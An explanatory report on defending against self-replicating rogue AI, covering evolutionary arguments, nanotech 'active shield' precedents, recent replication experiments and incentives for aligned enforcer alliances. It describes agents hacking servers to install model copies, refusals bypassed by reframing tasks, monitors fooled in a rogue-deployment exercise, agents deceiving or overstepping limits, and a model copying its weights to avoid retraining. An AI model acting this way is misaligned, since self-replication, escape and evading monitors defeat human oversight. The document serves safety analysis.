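# Can Aligned AI Systems Police and Outcompete Self-Replicating Rogue AI?

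## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI system is software that anyone with its files can copy, including, in principle, the system itself. Researchers who study the loss of human control over AI worry that a system could copy itself onto machines its developer does not run, earn or steal what it needs to stay there, and operate under nobody's control. Under one proposed defence, a much larger and richer population of AI systems that follow human instructions would find the runaway copies, cut off their money and computing power, and shut them down.

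Suppose a company has an AI agent (a language model set up to carry out long tasks by itself) working on its software. The agent gets hold of its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) through a badly configured account and copies them to a server it rents under a false name. There it does small programming jobs online for cryptocurrency, and after some weeks it can afford a second server and a second copy. Neither copy reports to the company any more. The cloud provider, the freelancing site and the currency exchange all run their own AI systems to look for fraud. One of these systems flags the false name, another traces the payments, and the cloud provider closes both accounts and wipes the disks. The search continues if a third copy is running at a provider that does not check its customers.

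In this report, an *aligned* AI system reliably does what the people entitled to direct it intend, and accepts correction from them. A *rogue* system acts outside the control of any person or organisation, so a self-spreading program that a criminal gang still controls does not count. A *replicator* can produce working copies of itself, whether or not it has gone rogue. A *lineage* is a system and all the copies and modified versions descended from it. The *enforcers* are the aligned systems tasked with stopping rogue lineages. The *incumbents* are the aligned systems, and the people and institutions behind them, that together hold most of the computing power, money and legal standing at the start.

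Requiring the defending AI systems to be aligned sets a high bar. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently led the AI safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that "modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent" (quoted in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*). So the defence must either wait for better systems or rely on AI enforcers that follow their instructions most of the time.

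### Copying, variation and selection

A population that copies itself may also evolve. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions under which natural selection acts on a population, living or not. Its members must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves.

AI systems meet the condition of inheritance most easily, because a copy of the weights carries over everything the parent learned. Variation is harder because perfect copies do not differ. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that most computer viruses multiply without any source of mutation, which makes them a marginal case of evolution at best. In an AI lineage, differences would more likely come from deliberate changes. A copy might retrain itself on its recent work, rewrite its standing instructions, or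 borrow parts of a newer model. Some copies would then reproduce more than others, since a copy that earns more can rent more servers and a copy that passes for an ordinary customer lasts longer. Enforcers would also do some of the selecting, because they remove the copies they can find and leave the hard-to-find ones to multiply.

A lineage can be a problem even if it doesn't evolve. Suppose developers get alignment right in 999 of every thousand systems. In most products, a fault rate of one in a thousand causes a limited amount of trouble, but the rate grows if the fault copies itself. Starting from one copy, a lineage that doubles every month passes a thousand copies in ten months and a million in twenty, if nothing removes any of them and the servers and money don't run out. It can also do serious harm long before it makes up a large share of the world's AI.

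A rogue lineage may also have an edge over aligned systems. Aligned systems obey the law, wait for approval and turn down profitable but harmful work. The speed, capability or growth they lose by doing so is their *constraint cost*. A rogue lineage avoids these losses, but it must hide and cannot go to court when a customer refuses to pay. It is an open question which side is held back more. Capability matters as well as numbers. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a post comparing several fictional scenarios of AI systems replicating over the cloud, sketches a timeline in which uncontrolled replication begins in mid-2026 with fairly weak systems. In October 2027 the leading company's most advanced system escapes after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer one. In that story, this single escape by a much stronger system matters more than a year of copying by weak ones.

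### Wild or domesticated?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the logic of selection to AI as a whole, escaped or not. His first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, with or without any such intention. His second is that selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies in competition adopt whatever works best. An agent under orders never to break the law has fewer options than one under orders not to get caught. Where lawbreaking pays, the second does better, and rivals imitate it. A few careful developers do not rescue the situation on this view, since less careful ones will build systems that outcompete theirs. (Hendrycks's own remedies include a coalition of AI systems that he calls an AI Leviathan.)

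Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers, grant that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies those conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs to breed and often killed dogs that attacked humans or did not breed them. Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI is domesticated so far by that test, because people decide which systems to train, release and retire, and GPT-4's successor did not emerge from competition among variant copies of GPT-4.

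The obvious objection to the comparison with domestication is that nobody breeds the products of a market. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both grew safer through decades of commercial and national rivalry, as customers, regulators and liability law penalised accidents. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it has far more uses and even its engineers do not fully understand it. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

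Another objection is that a clever system might work out what its selectors want and fake it. Their reply is that such a system must already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This seems right as a point about Darwinian explanation, but it does little to help anyone who has to deal with the deceptive system. They acknowledge that it would be small consolation after a catastrophe that natural selection was not to blame.

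The two sides mostly agree about escaped systems. Boudry and Friederich call animals "feral" when they regain control of their own reproduction, and say AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Such systems would compete for computing time and money, and could come under the blind selection that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich add that a sufficiently intelligent lineage might plan its own changes, in which case its evolution would not be blind, though it would still be outside human control.

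The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the defence has to do. If Hendrycks is right, competition also erodes the aligned population, so catching escapees solves only part of the problem. Boudry and Friederich instead think that most of the Darwinian danger comes from feral lineages, and that removing these lineages is how people keep the other systems domesticated.

### Four tasks

Stopping a rogue lineage takes four kinds of work. Detecting a copy means learning that it exists and where it runs. Starving it means denying it servers, payment accounts and stolen passwords. Shutting it down means stopping the program and deleting its stored weights, including dormant backups. Outcompeting it, which is the least like police work, means having aligned systems win the paid jobs, fix the software flaws and use the spare computing power that a rogue copy would have relied on.

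These tasks require different amounts of knowledge about the rogue copies. Shutting down a copy requires knowing which machine it is on. But a provider that checks every customer's identity can deny resources to copies it has never noticed, and a rogue AI that loses every freelance bid to a cheaper aligned AI runs out of money even if no one is looking for it.

All four lower the *reproduction number* R, which is the average number of new surviving copies each rogue copy makes before someone removes it. If a copy makes a new one every ten days on average and lasts thirty days, R is 3 and the population triples with each generation. If enforcers cut its average life to eight days, R drops to 0.8 and the population shrinks. Detection and shutdown shorten the life of each copy, while starving and outcompeting mostly slow the copying. *Containment* means keeping the rogue population small. *Eradication*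 means removing every copy, so it fails if even one offline backup survives.

Preventing escape in the first place is a separate task for the developer, whose staff can guard the weights, limit the accounts and tools an agent may use, and record what it does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how well this is working. METR scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and by what it did to avoid detection. It counts 25 incidents with elements of both, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

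That is fairly good news for prevention, but it has little bearing on the defence that comes afterwards. Once a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer has no log of it, so the enforcers must rely on billing records, network traffic and whatever other companies agree to share. The defence also does not address people who misuse AI systems they control, or a flaw shared by most of the supposedly aligned systems.

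### Shields against self-replicating machines

The idea is older than today's AI. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described microscopic machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. To stop dangerous ones, he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt them much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He thought a fixed wall would not be enough because organised, malicious attackers would eventually get through it.

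Drexler expected attackers to have a head start, because a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it. He therefore proposed starting with prevention, through sealed laboratories, built-in limits on the number of copies, and replicators unable to evolve. The last precaution looked easy, since he noted that most computer programs fail when changed at random. These measures would give defenders time to build the shields. After that, he argued, defenders would fight on their own territory, with stockpiles, local knowledge and allies. Whoever developed the technology first could use that lead to keep rivals from catching up, so the shields would face only what an attacker could gather in secret inside protected territory.

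His evidence was mostly analogy. Immune systems hold off microbes and police hold off criminals, though he admitted that failures had also been common. He extended this to AI in one sentence, arguing that since institutions can check other institutions, AI systems can probably control AI systems. He also rejected worldwide policing of research as "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease" and doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever, but both worries also apply to a permanent shield.

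In a 1997 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (Bostrom, 1997), Anders Sandberg suggested that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He also raised the question of how many resources they would need, pointing to the large amount of energy that animals use for immunity. Bostrom wondered whether "shield" was the right word for something that might have to permeate the whole territory it protected.

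Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out how much defence would be enough against "ecophagy", in which machines consume the living world to make more machines. Freitas found that faster replicators would be harder to hide, because they give off heat that satellites can see. A population slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, roughly the threshold for immediate detection by its effect on climate, would take about 20 months to consume the living world.

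Some of his cases leave much less time. Solar-powered machines drifting in the air could multiply in two days from a single machine to a layer that blocks sunlight. If observers noticed only when the layer was 1% complete, they would have about three and a half hours left, though sensitive dust monitors might give far earlier warning. For the clean-up, Freitas imagined defensive robots carrying a fine net that would cover the planet and sweep the atmosphere in a day. The robots would come from a million sites, about one per town, with 88 kilograms of them at each. He estimated that permanent surveillance, inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, would take only some 10 gigawatts, around 0.1% of the power humanity was then generating.

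He also gave a rule for the size of the defending force. To hold a population of replicators steady, the defenders need a total mass of

M(defenders) = (t / τ) × M(replicators)

where t is the time one defender takes to find and disable one replicator, and τ (tau) is the time a replicator takes to copy itself. For machines of equal size this is the point at which R equals 1. Freitas expected t to be much smaller than τ, so that a few defenders could hold off many replicators. He gave the defenders three advantages: they can prepare in advance, they do not have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less than building one. Only the first survives in full once the attackers stop multiplying and turn to destruction.

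Nobody has built such machines, so the estimates are untested. Drexler later tried to calm the alarm. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced a paper by him and Chris Phoenix on safe manufacturing and called the fear of runaway replicators "overactive".

The rule applies to AI more readily than the optimism does. If a rogue copy needs a week to set up another and an enforcer needs three weeks to track one down, the ratio reverses, and the defence needs three enforcers working for every rogue copy. Drexler's simple replicators had no intelligence, and those that Freitas studied unavoidably gave off heat. A rogue AI also uses power and processors, but so does every legitimate program in the same data centre, and a capable rogue AI may realise that someone is looking for it.

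## What can self-replicating AI do today?

AI agents can now break into a poorly protected computer, install a working copy of a language model on it, and have the copy attack the next machine. In 2026 several research groups demonstrated this on test networks they had built. Nobody has yet shown an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own operation, or one that survives for long while a competent defender tries to remove it.

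The usual standard comes from METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a set of abilities that a system must have all at once, including making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and turning it into more computing power. The set deliberately excludes escaping from the developer, because if someone steals or leaks the weights, the system has nothing to escape from. In 2024 METR developed the idea into a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A lineage of these agents must obtain its weights, get computing power, pay for what it can't steal, persist, and adapt when blocked.

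### Component tasks and whole copies

Two studies from 2025 came to opposite conclusions about how close AI systems were to replicating themselves. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, split replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, getting a copy running on new hardware, and keeping it there. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly.

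*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves from start to finish in an easier setting, where they already had access to the target machine and did not need to break in.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared these two studies and called the evidence speculative and conflicting. The studies conflict less than that suggests, because one tested many separate parts of replication and the other tested an easy version of the whole process. More importantly, the review points out that neither study shows sustained replication past realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The larger experiments of 2026, which the review did not factor into its verdict, don't show this either.

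Success rates on sub-tasks can also overstate a model's ability to replicate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates this ability by combining success rates on sub-tasks such as finding the model's own files and copying them between machines. The estimate will be too high if agents tend to fail when moving from one sub-task to the next, and the newer experiments suggest that they often do.

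### Obtaining the weights

This step is trivial for an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Some agents in the 2026 tests worked this out themselves and downloaded a copy from a public website instead of transferring their own files.

The strongest models are closed, and their weights are stored on their developers' servers. No closed model took its own weights in the replication experiments described here. But a closed model can install an open model instead. The installed model would be weaker than the closed one, though open models keep improving.

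An agent could also copy only its instructions, memory and tools, without the model's weights, and pay a commercial provider to run the model over the internet. This needs very little hardware, but the provider can stop the agent by closing its account.

### Getting computing power

A lineage can rent machines or steal them, and nearly all the new evidence is about stealing. The clearest results come from the research group Palisade. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade told an agent to break into a named server, find the login details stored there, and install a complete copy of a model and its *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model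 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | What it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
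| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to attack the server. Some models refused often, but Air and colleagues could often get around this by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone with an open model's weights can also retrain it not to refuse. Stronger models have come out since, so the same test would probably give higher numbers now.

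Most models were better at breaking into servers than at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, and many of the remaining failures occurred when it handed the copying to a second agent.

The copies could also copy themselves. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked a second server, and 6% at a third. Each server had a different flaw. In a separate demonstration, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada through servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

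A copy that fails can try again, so at a 6% success rate it would need about 17 tries for each new copy. A successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. If failures take about as long, 17 tries fit into a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. On these figures alone, the reproduction number R would be well above 1.

However, these figures hold only if there is always another easy target. Each test server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a web application firewall or software that detects intruders. The login details were stored where real web applications rarely keep them, and the agent knew the server's address from the start. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find reachable, badly protected machines with a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model, and few servers on the internet have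 one. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think is probably the main bottleneck.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, on an isolated imitation of a company network. The network had 33 machines, including Windows and Linux servers and small connected devices. The worm had no prior information about the network and ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

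The worm also needed far fewer GPUs, because copies on machines without one sent their questions to copies on machines that had one. A few powerful machines could therefore support many weak ones. At the start, some GPUs outside the company network, which the researchers treated as already hacked, answered these questions. But every machine on the network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues call this density of flaws artificial, and say that the experiment does not measure how well the worm finds scarce targets or evades monitoring.

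The newest study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), examined whether models could spread across much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. These devices are often badly secured, and their owners seldom check what is running on them. A model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order.

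GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and stronger models did complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, which left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 is unlikely to fit on a television box, since the earlier GLM-4.7 has 358 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman's warning is therefore a forecast. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may follow soon after. Zhou and Freeman expect these replicators to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

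If the forecast is right, it changes the enforcers' task. A lineage that needs data-centre GPUs depends on a fairly small number of companies that keep records and can cut it off. One that can run on household devices is slower and less intelligent, but it has millions of possible hosts and nobody is in charge of them.

### Earning money

Money is the step with the least evidence behind it. None of the three 2026 experiments required an agent to earn anything.

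Rental prices give a rough idea of what a self-replicating AI would have to earn. Air and colleagues put the cost of a single A100, the GPU that ran their smaller models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A copy that earns this much can pay its own rent but can't fund another copy. For the number of copies to double every month, each would have to earn about twice as much while using a false identity. Many human freelancers earn more than that, so a system that can do skilled work could too. But it would be competing for that work with aligned systems that have references and a bank account.

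An AI that uses cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is nearly the same as acquiring resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Early replication tests checked whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet, but this is the easy part, and success is little evidence that anyone would pay money into the wallet.

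Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen machines costs its operator nothing for each new infection. So a lineage of AIs that spreads this way may not need an income, as long as it can replace machines as fast as their owners notice and clean them.

### Persisting and adapting

Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week, but nobody was trying to remove it. Its design would have made removal harder, because copies could switch to another GPU machine when the one they depended on went down, and surviving copies could reinfect machines that a defender had cleaned. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and never told it to erase traces of its activity. Because the experiment included neither a defender nor concealment, it provides little evidence of how long such a worm would last on a real network.

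Researchers have only begun to test replication under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, added a scenario in which an agent with limited resources faces repeated threats of termination. The report's hacking tests also revealed a weakness that could hinder replication. Models often solved an easy or medium problem on the first try, but when they ran into errors, they failed to correct themselves or change strategy.

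Adapting to obstacles depends on that ability, and people can supply some of it from outside the model. Guan and colleagues' harness forced the model to drop an attack that wasn't working, showed it what it had already tried, and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks. With this help, the worm exploited three software flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. It read the published warnings and built working attacks from them. A few times, it also rewrote its own code to get around security controls without being asked.

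This is adaptation by individual copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts adaptation by selection, which has not yet been shown. The trial was too short to show it, with only seven generations in a week, and there was too little selection pressure because nobody removed the conspicuous copies.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable systems control them, and the more immediate worry with these systems is that an agent will misbehave without leaving the company's computers. METR calls this a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. Such agents would already have access to the company's best weights and fastest chips.

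METR studied rogue deployments by AI agents in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions.

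This assessment is the best available evidence that defenders currently have the upper hand, at least on their own systems. It will soon be out of date, because it covers February and March 2026 and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Anthropic's monitoring was also weaker than the conclusion might suggest. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher had a large advantage over today's models, though, because they could plan in private. Today's models do their hard thinking in text the company can read, and METR judged that monitors with access to similar notes from the researcher would have caught the researcher almost at once.

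80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains these agents' apparent motive as a side effect of training, which rewards models for being very aggressive about solving a problem or for convincing people they have solved it. An agent stuck on a hard task might therefore take more computing power than it is allowed. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

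The evidence on copying is similar. The UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason. In a 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without such documents.

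Agents have also reached real systems by mistake. In a 2026 test, Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation, but an unintended internet connection let them break into real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

A person could also start a lineage on purpose. This seems the more likely beginning for now, because the AI wouldn't need a motive or have to escape from a well-guarded company. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use worms, and the Qwen models and harnesses used in Air and colleagues' tests are free to download. The features that make such a worm hard for defenders to stop would also make it hard for its makers to recall, and it could keep running if they lost control of it or went to prison. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect, but they also want people to "prepare to deal with a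 world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

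## Why would aligned AI systems band together against rogue ones?

Most AI systems have no reason of their own to act against rogue copies. A bank's fraud detector monitors the bank's accounts, a coding agent writes code, and the companies that run them often compete. The proposed defence needs many such systems to act together, at some expense, against a lineage that may not have harmed most of them yet. Hendrycks argues that people could bring this about by helping AI systems form what he calls an AI Leviathan. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it to describe a state to which people give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order.

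### The case for an AI Leviathan

The argument begins with the claim that giving each AI system good instructions does not guarantee a good result overall. If every boat in a fishing fleet has an AI that maximises its owner's catch, together the boats can empty the sea, which none of the owners wanted. Systems with different goals will also get in each other's way. They therefore need common rules, and a rule has little effect if nobody enforces it.

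The next premise is that AI systems that agree on little else can still share an interest in not being dominated. An AI that schedules surgeries and one that trades shares would both fail at their jobs if a third system took over the computers they run on, so both have a reason to help stop it.

Aligned AI systems must also be able to act on that interest. Hendrycks wants developers to build, from the outset, the technical means for AI systems to cooperate openly. He points to the internet, which began as an academic tool with little thought for security, and engineers are still patching it decades later. The alliance also needs a way to hurt its target. Among humans, a small person with a pistol can stop a much larger one. Hendrycks admits that an equivalent may be hard to find against AI systems with few weaknesses.

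Hendrycks bases his model on human groups. In a 1993 paper quoted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why nomadic foragers are highly egalitarian when the African great apes, and humans living in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, have marked hierarchies. Boehm's answer was that foragers have a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the weak jointly dominate anyone who tries to rule them. A teaching summary from SIUE, an American university, gives the guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." The model appeals to Hendrycks because it doesn't require anyone to be unselfish, and he expects competition to favour selfish AI systems.

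One weakness in the comparison is that AI systems can store up money, computing power and stolen passwords, while Boehm's egalitarian foragers had little or no stored food. In this respect AI systems are more like settled farming societies, most of which the same summary describes as despotic. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes Boehm as seeing a "potentially explosive political tension" in any reverse dominance hierarchy.

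Hendrycks's alliance also differs from the defence proposed against rogue replicators in that its members have differing goals and join to protect themselves. Aligned enforcers would join because the people entitled to direct them told them to. An alliance formed for self-protection requires less of the AI systems, but it gives people less assurance about what it will do once it has won.

### How evenly power must be spread

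The alliance works only if no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose 100 agents each hold 1% of the power, where power means whatever decides a conflict between them, such as computing resources, money or skill. If one goes rogue, the other 99 together have 99 times its power. Even if each of them commits only 5% of its power, they still bring almost five times as much as the rogue has.

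Now suppose one agent holds 55% and the other 99 share the remaining 45%, or about 0.45% each. If this agent goes rogue, it outweighs the others by 55 to 45 even when they all join forces and commit everything they have, so better coordination can't close the gap.

More generally, if the rogue holds a share s of all power, the others must commit a fraction f of theirs, where

f > s / (1 − s)

The share of its computing that the alliance must give to the fight, f, is about 1% against a rogue with 1% of the power, 43% against one with 30%, and 82% against one with 45%. So the alliance would get into trouble well before any rogue held half of the power, because hospitals, banks and electricity companies can't give up 43% of their computing and still do their work.

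A lineage that starts as one stolen copy on one rented server is far below these levels. The condition matters more if a leading company's best system escapes, or if a lineage grows for a long time before anyone notices. Hendrycks thinks power among AI systems could become very uneven, as wealth has among people. The number of agents also depends on how independent they are, since a thousand copies of one model count as a thousand agents only if they would not all take the same side. If the agent with 55% is an aligned enforcer, it can do the policing alone, but the danger then comes from whoever controls it.

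### Who pays

Even if the members together have enough power to stop a rogue lineage, they may not use it. Everyone benefits when the lineage disappears, including those who did nothing, so each member would rather leave the work to others. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

In a hypothetical group of 100 members, each member can spend one unit on enforcement. Each unit spent prevents five units of damage that would have fallen equally on all members, so it spares each member 0.05 units. The table shows one member's net gain compared with no enforcement by anyone.

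| | The other 99 pay | None of the others pays |
|---|---|---|
| Member pays | +4 | −0.95 |
| Member does not pay | +4.95 | 0 |
| Member does not pay, and there is a fine of 2 | +2.95 | −2 |

Without a fine, a member is 0.95 better off not contributing, whatever the others do. If all of them reason this way, nobody contributes and each ends up with 0 instead of 4. Punishing the rogue benefits the group as long as each unit spent prevents more than one unit of damage, but it benefits a member acting alone only if that member would suffer more than a fifth of the damage.

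A very large cloud provider might have enough at stake to pursue rogue copies in its own interest. Spreading power evenly makes the alliance strongest in theory, but it also gives each member the least reason to contribute.

States face a version of this free-riding problem with fewer and larger players. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. Each rival has so much to lose that it may act without waiting for the others, so free-riding should be less of an obstacle for states than for companies, few of which would lose as much to a small rogue lineage.

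A fine of 2 for failing to pay makes paying the better choice in both columns. Any fine above 0.95 would be enough if inspectors caught every member that failed to pay, but it would have to exceed 1.90 if they caught only half. Inspecting and fining also cost money, and the members would again prefer someone else to do it. Human societies mostly solve this by using taxes to pay police to enforce the rules.

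Aligned AI makes collective enforcement easier in one respect, because an aligned system assigned to hunt rogue copies will do so whether or not it benefits. But someone still has to decide how many of these enforcers to run, and a company may prefer to use its chips for paying customers. A government can require enforcement from the companies it regulates, but it has much less power over a foreign provider that earns money from rogue customers while the damage happens elsewhere.

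Incentives might get enforcers to do their job even if they are not fully aligned. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, points out that people already know how to get work out of agents with other interests, by tying their rewards to results. If AI systems are indifferent to risk, such contracts might work as well as anyone could wish. If they dislike risk, they will shirk too much, though they may still do a fair amount of work. Cowen's main complaint is that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions without first putting such incentives into a formal model.

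### Police and informers

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that if someone builds badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. To keep the good systems ahead, he wants developers to publish their models, so that progress is as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". He also thinks AI systems will have no urge to dominate unless someone builds it into them, which would keep the bad ones rare. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power in companies with proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

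However, publishing a model gives it to criminals at the same time as everyone else, so the defenders' lead would have to come mostly from having more computing power and more people. The interviewer also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if AI were open source. LeCun replied that American police keep a legal monopoly even though many people own very powerful weapons. But guns don't copy themselves, whereas a self-replicating AI could multiply before the police found it.

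At a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. If he is right, this may handicap AI enforcers more than the rogue systems they police. A self-replicating AI can fail at most of its break-ins, as some of the agents in Palisade's tests did, and still spread, but an enforcer that often shuts down the wrong customer's servers will soon lose its authority to shut down any.

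In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people, though imperfectly, is making them compete with each other in arenas with rules, such as courts, markets and elections. He wants to do the same with AI systems by making them separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength" and rewarding those that report each other's misdeeds, perhaps with more memory or processing power. He thinks this could keep working after AI systems become too fast and clever for human regulators, because the systems watching for misdeeds would improve too.

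AI systems can report a culprit only if they can identify it, so Brin would have every advanced system keep a registered identity in one particular piece of hardware, which he calls a "Soul Kernel". The rest of the system could run anywhere. Customers and other AI systems could check this identity before doing business. A less capable system would need a registered one to vouch for it. An advanced system that refused to register would have no legitimate customers.

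Refusing to do business with rogue AIs takes little effort, so it partly addresses the free-rider problem. A company that turns away unidentified customers protects itself from fraud and also denies rogue copies its services. Refusal would do little, though, against rogue copies running on stolen machines.

An AI system that earns processing power for each rogue it reports benefits from a steady supply of rogues, so it might let some multiply or even create them. Hendrycks tells the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed cobras. Cowen thinks the story is probably false, but the incentive is real. Paying AI systems to keep the number of rogue copies low would avoid this problem, but only if someone could count the copies. Brin writes of his scheme, "I don't know that it will work", but he claims that nothing else can.

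### Bengio's objections

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio agrees in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems "of comparable intelligence" should help against a rogue one. But he mainly fears that someone could find a better algorithm, train it with the huge amounts of data and computing power already in use, and suddenly have a system far more capable than all the others. In the earlier example, an agent could go from 1% of the power to 55% before the others had time to respond.

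Bengio's later essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* disputes the claim that good AI will win because there are more good people. Bengio argues that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI. An AI system may pursue its owner's harmless goal by gathering power or resisting shutdown, so even if most people are good, most AI systems might not be.

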